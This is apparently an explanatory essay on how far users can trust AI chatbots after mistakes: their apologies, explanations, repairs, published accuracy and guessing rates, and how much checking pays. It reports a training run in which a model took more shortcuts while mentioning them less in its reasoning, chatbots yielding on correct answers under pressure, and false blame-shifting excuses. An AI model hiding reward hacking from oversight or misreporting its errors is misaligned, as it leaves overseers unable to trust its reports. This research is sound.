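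But an explanation may be wrong, like any other answer. In one of Magnus and colleagues' examples, a user asked a chatbot running on Meta's Llama model why it couldn't provide links to its sources. It first wrote that links might infringe copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, it replied that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. It added that it had no insight into the reasons and should not have mentioned copyright. The second explanation may be closer to the truth, but the chatbot gave it under the same kind of pressure that makes chatbots withdraw correct answers.

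When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon in a story was a man, its output attributed this to "a subconscious bias on my part". The chatbot had probably learned the phrase from people describing themselves. The explanation doesn't help a user predict when the mistake will recur, beyond what the mistake itself already suggested.

Even the reasoning that many models write out before they answer can leave out what they did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts that scored well without properly doing the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

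The model was not taking fewer shortcuts. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, according to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in shortcut-related words.

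By the end of training, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence that the model didn't take one. Suppose the model takes a shortcut on 20% of tasks throughout training and never mentions one that it hasn't taken. When its reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that it took one is 3% at the start of training and 8% at the end.

This run shows that training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Similarly, if a developer trained a chatbot to produce the apologies users rate most highly, it might get better at sounding sorry while inventing just as many cases. The run was small, was not part of any released model, and concerned reasoning before an answer rather than explanations after a mistake, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot misdescribes its own errors.

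The lawyer can put more weight on explanations that refer to something on record. Many products show whether the chatbot searched the web or opened a file, so the lawyer can easily check a claim like "I did not run a search." An explanation like "I was careless" is harder to check and would fit almost any mistake.

### Three things "fixed" could mean

If a chatbot says it will get citations right from now on, the improvement could come from a correction within the conversation, a note in its memory or a change to the model. The three last for different lengths of time, and a user needs different evidence for each:

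| Repair | How long it lasts | Evidence a user can get |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the conversation | Until the conversation ends, at most | Right answers to similar questions later in the same conversation |
| Note in memory | Until someone deletes it or turns memory off | The saved note, and right answers in a new conversation |
| Change to the model | Until the developer changes the model again | An announcement, and right answers in a new conversation with memory off |

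A correction can hold within a conversation because the chatbot's input includes the earlier messages, so the lawyer's complaint is still there when the chatbot writes its next citation. But as Magnus and colleagues point out, many chatbots keep nothing once the user closes the window. Others can draw on earlier conversations, but free versions may lack this feature, and users may turn it off for privacy or not know whether they have it.

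A note in memory is only an instruction, so "Look up every citation" will not help if the chatbot can't search a database. The note also does nothing for other users, and the chatbot may apply it too widely. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's current guidelines tell its models to use what they remember about a user without overgeneralising from it.

Only the developer can change the model. If a chatbot has no memory of past conversations, its claim to have learned from the lawyer's complaint can be true only until that conversation ends.

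The lawyer can tell the three apart by asking similar questions in the same conversation, then in a new one with memory on, and then in another with memory off. If the answers are right only in the original conversation, the correction applied only there. If they go wrong again only when memory is off, the saved note was preventing the mistake. If they are right in all three, the model may have changed, or the original mistake may have been a random error that needed no repair.

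A few right answers are weak evidence of any of these. If the chatbot used to invent one citation in ten, it would still produce ten real ones in a row about 35% of the time without any repair. Ten real citations therefore multiply the odds of a complete repair by just under three, about as much as an apology from the second advisor in the first table. Multiplying the odds by more than 20 would take 29 real citations in a row.

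AI companies' announcements are better evidence that something changed than that a particular fault is gone. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list new models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and changes to the company's guidelines. A lawyer who reads about a new model in these notes still has to check whether it invents cases.

Updates do not always improve a system, though people tend to assume they do. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct a computer agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new version of the agent. In a group that received only a notice of each update, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the participant had corrected it, and 65% improved its average score over 18 different boards.

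The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw both versions on the board they had just corrected, and others saw them on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the corrected board chose the better version 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw the board with the largest difference. All participants had read beforehand that updates could make the agent worse.

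Watching the corrected board was still more convincing. Participants who saw it agreed more strongly that it helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55). The lawyer who asks about the same false citation again and gets a correct answer has run an equivalent test, but would learn more by asking for precedents on another point of law.

The experiment used a simple game, and the researchers could choose the most revealing board because they knew how both versions scored on every board. Chatbot users don't have such scores, but they can save the questions an old model got wrong, add some it got right, and ask the new model all of them. The questions the old model got right matter because an update can also introduce new mistakes.

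### Can a machine apologise at all?

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots only produce text that looks like an apology. They start from the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal of a full apology, which has twelve features, including accepting responsibility, feeling sorrow and committing to reform. A chatbot's reply has few of these and is closer to a recorded apology for a wait on the phone. But many human apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, so this comparison alone doesn't show that a chatbot's apology isn't a real one.

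Magnus and colleagues' main argument is that apologising is an act in which a speaker takes responsibility for something they did. This requires beliefs about oneself and the ability to change one's behaviour on purpose, and they hold that chatbots have neither. A sentence like "the case does not exist" only describes the world, so it can be useful even if its source has no beliefs. Even if a chatbot does better after an apology, the improvement doesn't come from a change of heart that the apology expressed.

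Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry directs the user only to an imaginary fact about the chatbot. They are answering the suggestion that users could treat its apology as a useful pretence, which is how the philosopher Fintan Mallory defends chatbots' statements. On his view, treating a chatbot's text as testimony directs the user to claims about the world. Similarly, someone who tells a friend to look just above Orion's belt can help the friend find a real place without believing there is a hunter in the sky.

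However, they allow that a chatbot's apologies would give users information about the world if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had made none. This is the likelihood test again. In people, remorse is evidence of improvement because those who regret a mistake usually try not to repeat it. A chatbot's apology could be informative without remorse if the developer made it depend on whether the chatbot had made a mistake and whether the fault remained.

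Makoto Kureha's *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (2023) raises a different worry, which would apply even to an informative apology. It defines an apology as admitting that one did something, that it was wrong and that one is responsible. Present robots can't be responsible for what they do, so their apologies can lead people to blame the machine instead of the people behind it. Microsoft apologised after its chatbot Tay posted hate speech in 2016, and Kureha thinks this was right because the company had not tested Tay properly.

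Misplaced blame can also make a fault less likely to be fixed. If only the developer can fix it, an apology that satisfies the user may remove the pressure on the developer to do so. Kureha gives the example of a robot that injures a child, apologises and promises to improve. The child may trust it again although nobody has changed anything. Kureha considers having the robot automatically report the error to its developers, but objects that the person hearing the apology still couldn't tell whether anyone had corrected it.

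Kureha doesn't rule out all apologies by machines. When the android Erica fails to recognise speech, it says it is sorry that it didn't hear and asks the person to repeat the sentence. Nobody has done anything seriously wrong, and people apologise to each other in such cases too. Kureha thinks whether a machine should apologise depends on how badly the people behind it have failed and how far users really blame the machine.

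Erica's apology also helps the two sides coordinate, because the person learns that their last sentence did not get through and that they should repeat it. A chatbot's apology can likewise make clear which answer it has withdrawn, so that neither the user nor the chatbot builds on it later. The information is useful even without an apology, as in "Please disregard the second case, which I can't verify." An apology such as "I'm sorry for any confusion" doesn't help in this way because it doesn't identify the withdrawn answer.

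### Is it wrong to blame something else because it works?

Some of the experiments on trust repair found that people's reliance on an AI recovered more when it blamed its mistake on something external. A developer could therefore keep more users by having its chatbot blame every mistake on the user's wording or a poor source. Whether such an explanation is acceptable depends mainly on whether it is true. If a database did contain a false entry, saying so helps the user and may lead someone to correct the entry.

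A false excuse probably restores trust because it suggests that the mistake won't recur. If the cause is inside the AI, users who believe the excuse will be unprepared when the mistake happens again. They may also waste effort on the wrong remedy, such as rewording a question that was already clear. If the chatbot offers the excuse after every mistake, users can't learn anything from it even when it happens to be true, because they would have seen the same excuse if it were false (a likelihood ratio of 1).

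The designers of Erica, an android, used shifting blame to keep a conversation going. If Erica still can't understand after apologising, it can ask the person to speak louder and more plainly, which moves some of the responsibility to them. Kureha describes the aim as sharing responsibility so that the person keeps cooperating. This does little harm when the person only has to repeat a sentence, and they may have mumbled. It would be much worse for a medical chatbot to blame its own dosage error on how a patient described their symptoms.

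After a mistake, a developer could tell users how often the AI is right instead of giving them a convenient excuse. Either could lead to better decisions by keeping users from abandoning an AI that is still more accurate than they are, but an excuse could also keep them relying on a bad one.

A true explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. A chatbot may correctly blame its mistake on a false database entry without mentioning that it also failed to check the entry against a second source. It will come across other false entries, so a lawyer who uses it needs to know both causes.

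### What developers ask of their models

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for how its models should behave, rests on five values. The one most closely related to apologies is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a chatbot should not claim to have looked up a case when it hasn't, or promise to remember a correction that it will lose.

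The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible and not get around monitoring or correction, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An earlier update, in August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A complaint about a correct answer rests on a false premise, so a model that follows this guidance should presumably correct the user instead of giving in.

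The 2025 version dealt more directly with ordinary mistakes. OpenAI (2025) listed "execution errors", such as a wrong medication dosage, as a separate kind of risk from a model pursuing the wrong goal. Its recommendations for limiting their impact included expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects. According to Mowshowitz, who would have kept the two kinds apart, the current version puts both under failures that originate with the model. The distinction matters after a mistake because the lawyer has to watch for slips if the chatbot confused two similar case names, but has reason to doubt every convenient answer if it invented a case to give a satisfying answer.

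Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and says Anthropic's puts more emphasis on character and virtue. How closely a model follows its developer's approach matters more to the lawyer than which approach the developer takes.

OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", its guidelines for how they should behave (quoted in KIberblick). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the document a north star and presents tests that measure how well models follow it. Such tests are better evidence about a chatbot's replies than the guidelines, which give users a standard for judging a reply but little reason to believe it.

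### A good reply and a poor one

Suppose the lawyer writes that the second of three cases in an answer does not exist. A poor reply might read:

> You're absolutely right, and I sincerely apologise for the confusion. I understand how frustrating this must be. I have learned from this mistake and will make sure that all my citations are accurate from now on.

This reply would fit any complaint about any citation, including a mistaken one. It leaves the other two cases standing and makes a promise that the chatbot may have no means of keeping. A better reply might read:

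> I withdraw the second case. I gave all three citations without running a search, so the other two may be wrong too. I can't search a case database here, so you would need to check them in an official one before using them. I won't remember this correction in a new conversation.

In the second reply, the chatbot withdraws a specific claim, gives a cause that the lawyer can check against the conversation record, and warns about two more possible mistakes. It does not claim to have fixed anything. Adding "I'm sorry" would do no harm. The reply would be as poor as the first if it were untrue, for example if the chatbot had run a search and misread the results, or if it kept notes between conversations.

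Suppose instead that the case did exist and the lawyer had mistyped the name. The same chatbot should then stand by the citation and give the court's reference, so that the lawyer can look it up. If it would withdraw the real case just as readily, the lawyer cannot tell from "Please disregard the second case" whether the case exists.

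## Do published track records help people rely on AI correctly?

Developers and independent testers publish figures on how often AI systems are right, so users need not depend on what a chatbot writes about itself. A lawyer might come across five kinds of disclosure:

| Disclosure | Example | What it helps the lawyer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | "Right about 80% of deadlines" | Whether to use the chatbot |
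| Comparison with a human or another tool | "Junior lawyers got 70% of the same deadlines right" | Whom to ask |
| Accuracy by type of question | "95% on routine deadlines, 65% on unusual ones" | Which questions to give it |
| Typical mistakes | "Often ignores court holidays" | Which answers to doubt, and what to look for |
| Confidence in each answer | "60% sure of this date" | Whether to accept this answer |

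Overall accuracy and overall comparisons with another advisor are the same for every answer, so they can't help the lawyer tell a right answer from a wrong one. Accuracy by type, typical mistakes and confidence can help if they differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose the chatbot gets 80% of deadlines right, and the lawyer alone would get 70% right, whether they are routine or unusual. If the lawyer knows only this, the best plan is to follow the chatbot every time. Now suppose half the deadlines are routine, and the lawyer also knows that the chatbot gets 95% of those right and 65% of the unusual ones. The lawyer can then follow the chatbot on routine deadlines and work out the rest alone, which raises accuracy from 80% to 82.5%. Separate accuracy figures for each kind of deadline help more when the chatbot's performance is more uneven. If it got 99% of routine deadlines and 61%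 of unusual ones right, its overall accuracy would still be 80%, but the lawyer could reach 84.5%.

### Stated accuracy and accuracy seen first-hand

People give a published figure less weight once they have seen an AI's accuracy for themselves. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 people read profiles of real speed daters and predict whether each would want to see their date again. Participants made a first guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some read that the model's accuracy on earlier daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read no figure. After 20 of the 40 predictions, participants saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone.

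Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the others. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the screen, and 1.4% after it. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

The stated figures were genuine results from four models that Yin and colleagues had tested on 500 daters, but the experiment used only cases on which the models made identical predictions. A published score can mislead in the same way outside the laboratory, because a model's accuracy on the test may differ from its accuracy on the questions a particular user asks.

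In a second experiment, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. Among people who saw it get everything right, those who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60%. Among people who saw it get 55% right, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. But in a third experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the figure still mattered after people saw the model perform poorly. Seeing poor performance therefore probably reduces the influence of stated accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

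It is reasonable to set aside a stated accuracy of 90% after a model gets only 11 of 20 cases right. A model that accurate would do that badly or worse only about six times in 100,000, so the more likely explanation is that the figure does not apply to these cases. A score of 16 out of 20 is much weaker evidence against the figure, because the same model would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) used the same dating task and concluded that people may rely too heavily on accuracy they have seen in a small number of trials.

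A published accuracy figure can also raise trust when it should not. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to detect deception with a model's help. Telling them the model's accuracy made them trust its predictions more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. When Lai and Tan also explained the figure as a frequency, such as five right out of ten, a claim of 50% had almost no effect. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) later found no significant increase in trust from an accuracy statement and guidelines, so the effect may not be dependable.

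### Overall accuracy against accuracy on similar cases

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several disclosures directly. Their 272 participants judged from a short profile whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
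|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, and the AI's accuracy overall and for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups in the last two rows did significantly better than people without an AI. They also did slightly better than the AI would have done alone.

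The 80% statement made people follow the AI more, but not more selectively. Their odds of following a prediction were about a third higher than those of participants who saw only the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong. The increase for wrong predictions, taken alone, could be due to chance, since there were only eight of them. This pattern is expected because the figure was the same for every prediction.

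Figures for the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases did make people more selective about following it. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight mistakes so that these figures were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Participants who saw the figures followed the AI less often on the first four but more often on the others. Because the researchers set this balance, the experiment doesn't show how often a real system's confidence would mislead people. Behzad and colleagues think accuracy on similar cases calibrated trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

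### Describing where an AI fails

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students followed a chatbot's diagnostic advice about as much whether or not they had read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific falsehoods it gave them.

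More specific descriptions seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe work by Cabrera and colleagues in which reading about where an AI tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately in three different kinds of task. A lawyer who has read that a chatbot ignores court holidays, rather than just that it makes mistakes, knows which deadlines to look up and doesn't have to check all of them or pick some at random.

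The evidence is limited, though. None of the reviewed studies compared topics where AI often makes mistakes with topics where it makes fewer, so it is unclear whether people are naturally more careful with, say, medical answers or citations. A list of known weaknesses might also lead people to assume that the AI is reliable at everything else. And AI abilities are so uneven that developers may find it hard to describe them both briefly and accurately.

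### Confidence in each answer

Showing people an AI's stated probability can help them catch its mistakes, but it can also make them reject good advice. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 24.6% of the problems right without an AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% right with one, depending on what accompanied its predictions. When participants saw the AI's probability, they recovered from 37.5% of its wrong predictions and agreed with 75.8% of its right ones. When they saw an explanation written by a language model, they recovered from 16.2% of the wrong predictions and agreed with 84.2% of the right ones.

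Whether probabilities or explanations are better depends on how accurate the AI is. At those rates, the two groups would get the same number of problems right if the AI were right 72% of the time. With a less accurate AI, people would do better with probabilities. With a more accurate one, they would do better with explanations, simply because they would override it less. In the experiment itself, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that had an AI.

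Explanations often increase people's reliance on AI without making them more selective. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed right predictions more than wrong ones, especially when they saw only the prediction. Adding explanations increased reliance mostly on wrong predictions. Blanchard and colleagues also found that explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete.

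Rechkemmer and Yin found less support for confidence scores. The model's confidence affected whether people believed its predictions were right, but did not reliably affect whether they followed them. Its stated and observed accuracy affected both. However, their groups differed in whether the model was generally confident, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether people can use confidence to tell one model's better answers from its worse ones.

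Chatbots add a further difficulty because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, language models tend to write confidently and cannot yet express uncertainty reliably. If a chatbot is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, giving that figure is worse than giving none. In the betting game, confident mistakes did long-lasting damage to trust.

Like disclosures, other measures meant to help people rely on AI appropriately have had mixed effects. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, such measures had positive effects in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

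### Does a published record soften the reaction to a mistake?

In principle, it should, because one mistake lowers an estimate less when there is more evidence behind it.

The experiment by Behzad and colleagues gives some indirect support for publishing track records. Participants who had read the 80% figure kept following the AI more often than those who had not, although both groups saw the same mistakes. But they may simply have trusted it more from the start. They also followed its wrong predictions more, so a figure that discourages people from abandoning a good advisor can increase their reliance on its bad advice.

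An inflated accuracy figure may make people react worse to an AI's mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues found that after seeing a summary of 20 predictions, people mostly followed the model more if it had been more accurate than they were, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A developer who advertises 95% accuracy for a system that is right 80% of the time may therefore lose users who would have stayed if the developer had advertised 80%. However, participants were reacting to the summary, not to a single mistake. A direct test would give only some people an accurate track record, then measure everyone's reliance just before and just after the first mistake.

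### How often does a model guess?

Accuracy alone does not distinguish a chatbot that leaves a hard question unanswered from one that invents an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the difference with a set of factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 expert-level questions in six fields, including law and health. Models have to answer from memory, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

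guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions)

One published measure is how often a model that fails to get a question right gives a wrong answer rather than, for example, declining to answer. In November 2026, this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

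It would be easy to read this as meaning that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. To find the share of answers that are right, one also needs the accuracy, a, which is the share of all questions that the model gets right. With g as the guessing rate, and leaving partly right answers aside:

P(right | answered) = a / (a + (1 − a)g)

Suppose both models could answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Astra would guess on 59% of the other 40, so it would give about 24 wrong answers and leave 16 questions unanswered, and 72% of its answers would be right. Argon would give about two wrong answers and leave 38 unanswered, so 97% of its answers would be right.

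The assumption that both models know equally much is only for illustration. The table shows how the result changes with accuracy:

| Accuracy on all questions | Answers that are right, g = 0.59 | Questions answered, g = 0.59 | Answers that are right, g = 0.04 | Questions answered, g = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 53% | 75% | 94% | 42% |
| 60% | 72% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| 80% | 87% | 92% | 99% | 81% |

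A model with high accuracy can therefore guess often even though most of its answers are right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current test, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. This gives a guessing rate of about 57%, nearly as high as Astra's, but about 87% of the answers it gave were right.

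Models with very different accuracy can also give about equally reliable answers. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a guessing rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. By the formula, 44% of the answers GPT-5 gave were right, compared with 42% of Haiku's. Haiku's answers were about as reliable despite its lower accuracy because it attempted far fewer questions.

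Models can avoid mistakes by declining to answer, but they become less useful if they decline too often. In the tests in *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, both gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions. Llama got 30% wrong and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer much more often. Three other models declined about half of the questions or more, which would make them tiresome to use. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model that cannot answer should tell the user where to find reliable information.

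### What a benchmark score leaves out

A user's questions may be very different from the test questions. Artificial Analysis chooses questions that are hard for the best models and does not let the models search, while a lawyer may ask easier questions of a chatbot that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for easier or harder questions. They also found that the top models in the six fields came from three companies, so the best model overall may not be the best for law.

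The score also measures how well the model performs alone, not how well people perform when they use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. These participants did worse than the models did on their own, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

Published track records go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A user still relying on the old figure would have been far too suspicious of the new model's answers.

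The tests also change. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell as a result. The guessing rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra are therefore not comparable.

Small samples are a problem mainly for detailed figures, which are usually the ones that would help a user most. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current test has 3,000 questions and is run once per model. If Astra missed 40% of them, chance alone could shift its guessing rate by about three percentage points either way. If a sixth of the questions were about law, its guessing rate for law could shift by about seven points either way.

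Developers also choose what to publish. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had quietly raised some of the scores it published for GPT-6 Astra. The company noted on its blog that the scores were "the maximum at any effort", so a user on an ordinary setting may get worse results. Luck also inflates the maximum. If a model is right 80% of the time and takes five separate tests of 100 questions, its best score will average about 85%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI did not always properly explain in its technical documentation how it had run the tests.

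Independent testing removes some of this discretion, but developers could still train a model on published questions. Artificial Analysis checks for this by keeping some questions private. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, so there is little sign that the models had learned the public ones.

All this affects how much weight a published figure deserves. The counting rule can express that weight as a prior strength, the number of observations the figure is worth. Suppose a lawyer reads that 87% of a model's answers are right, then checks 20 of its answers on the firm's own questions and finds 14 right. If the lawyer treats the published figure as worth 3,000 observations, the new estimate is still 87%. If the published test differed so much from the firm's questions that the figure is worth only 20 observations, the estimate falls to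 about 79%. A model that was right 87% of the time would get 14 or fewer right only about 4% of the time, which favours the lower estimate.

### What the law requires

Few laws make developers publish accuracy figures. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, requires that users know when they are dealing with AI and that AI-generated content be identifiable, but neither requirement involves disclosing how often the AI is right.

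Article 15 of the Act goes further, but only for systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers of these systems must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Ordinary chatbots do not usually count as high-risk. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

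### Forecasting as the favourable case

Public forecasting avoids several of these problems. On sites such as Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for the same future events, and the site scores both once the outcomes are known. The answers can't be in a model's training data because they don't exist yet. Users can also compare the AI with people who faced the same questions, so neither looks better just because its questions were easier.

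Forecasts also come with a probability that anyone can later check. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of:

(probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose ten of 20 events happen. Forecaster A gives every event a probability of 50% and scores 0.25. Forecaster B gives ten events 90%, of which nine happen, and the other ten 10%, of which one happens. B scores 0.09. Both are well calibrated, since events happen as often as they predict, but only B's forecasts help people tell which events are more likely. A single figure for an AI's overall accuracy has the same weakness as A's forecasts, because it doesn't help people tell which answers are more likely to be right.

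Such a record also makes it easier to judge an apparent mistake. Events that B thinks are 90% likely should fail to happen one time in ten, so a single failure does not necessarily mean that B made an error. A higher failure rate over many forecasts would count against B, but ten forecasts are too few to show this. If B's 90% forecasts are accurate, the chance of two or more failures in ten is 26%. If such events really happen only 80% of the time, the chance is 62%. With a hundred forecasts, the chance of 20 or more failures is only 0.2% if B's forecasts are accurate, and 54% if the events happen 80% of the time.

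Even a long public record covers only a specific model used with specific instructions and sources. A chatbot that runs on the same model may forecast worse when a user asks it a casual question, and a good record of forecasting elections is weak evidence that the model can predict court rulings.

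## How much checking does costly advice need after a mistake?

The lawyer can use a published record or experience to estimate how often a chatbot is right. Whether its next answer needs checking also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much effort a check takes and how many mistakes the check would catch.

Suppose the chatbot gives a filing deadline. Let p be the chance that the date is right, L the loss if it is wrong and the lawyer follows it, k the cost of checking, and d the share of wrong dates that a check would catch. A lawyer who follows the date without checking can expect to lose:

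(1 − p) × L

A lawyer who checks pays k every time, and still loses L if the date is wrong and the check misses it:

k + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

Checking is therefore the cheaper option when:

k < (1 − p) × L × d

Suppose a missed deadline would cost $10,000 and a check would catch 90% of wrong dates. If the lawyer estimates that the chatbot gets 98% of dates right, a check is worth up to 0.02 × $10,000 × 0.9, or $180. The lawyer then catches a wrong date in another case and lowers the estimate to 96%, using the counting rule with a prior strength of 48. A check is now worth up to $360. Its value has doubled because the estimated chance of a wrong date has doubled, from 2% to 4%.

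### More checking or a different advisor?

Suppose a check takes $200 of the lawyer's time. Working out the date without the chatbot would take $300, and the lawyer would get it right 97% of the time, which adds an expected loss of another $300. The table shows the expected cost of each option:

| | Chatbot right 98% of the time | Chatbot right 96% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the chatbot without checking | $200 | $400 |
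| Check the chatbot's date | $220 | $240 |
| Work out the date alone | $600 | $600 |

The lawyer does best to follow the chatbot before the mistake and to check it afterwards. Working alone costs the most in both cases, and would become the best option only if the chatbot's accuracy fell below 60%. A small loss of trust can therefore be enough to justify spending twice as much on checks, but far too small to justify abandoning the chatbot.

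The mistake changes whether a check is worth making only if the check costs between $180 and $360. Cheaper checks were already worth making, and more expensive ones still aren't. The stakes often matter more than the mistake. If a wrong answer would cost only $50, a check is worth $1.80 at 96%, so a user can reasonably keep following an AI that has just been wrong about a shop's opening hours.

How well the check catches errors matters just as much. If the lawyer only asks the chatbot whether it is sure, and this catches one wrong date in ten, the check is worth $40 instead of $360.

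The formula leaves out the cost of replacing a wrong date once the lawyer has caught it, and the cost of rejecting a right date by mistake. Both make checking slightly less worthwhile. But every check also improves the lawyer's estimate of p, which is a reason to check a few answers even when checking isn't worthwhile under the formula. A small firm that one large loss could ruin should spend more on checks than the amount justified by the formula, because it can't rely on losses averaging out.

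### Invented citations are cheap to check

Looking up a case takes about a minute, which costs $5 for a lawyer who bills $300 an hour. Searching an official database catches perhaps 99% of nonexistent cases. If filing an invented citation would cost $10,000 in fines and lost business, the lawyer should look up every citation even if the chatbot invents only one in 1,900. Finding a false citation shouldn't change this habit, because the checks were already worth making.

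Lawyers have nevertheless filed many such citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with nonexistent cases and then stood by it. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT had said yes. This check had little chance of catching the mistake.

Even quick checks are easy to skip because most of them turn up no error. If a chatbot invents one citation in 50, then 49 out of 50 searches feel like wasted effort. The person who would have to check may also bear little of the loss from a mistake. If a client would bear 90% of the cost of a missed deadline and the lawyer the rest, a check worth $360 to the two of them together is worth only $36 to the lawyer.

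Looking up a case shows that it exists, but not that it supports the argument. The lawyer has to read the judgment to check that, which might cost $100. With L at $10,000 and d at 0.9, reading it is not quite worthwhile if the chatbot describes 99% of judgments correctly, but it is at 98%. So one visible mistake could reasonably change whether the lawyer reads the judgment.

People also tend to defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is partly sensible, since fewer checks are worthwhile when each one takes more work. But being hard to check doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. If the stakes are high and there is no practical way to check, the user may do better to get the advice elsewhere.

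### Relying less, or relying more selectively?

A lawyer can follow a chatbot about as often as they should and still follow it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the losses from these two faults. Their reliance level is essentially the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then work out how well an ideal decision-maker would do, who has the same information and knows how likely each side is to be right given that information:

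reliance loss = best possible result − best result at the person's reliance level

discrimination loss = best result at the person's reliance level − the person's actual result

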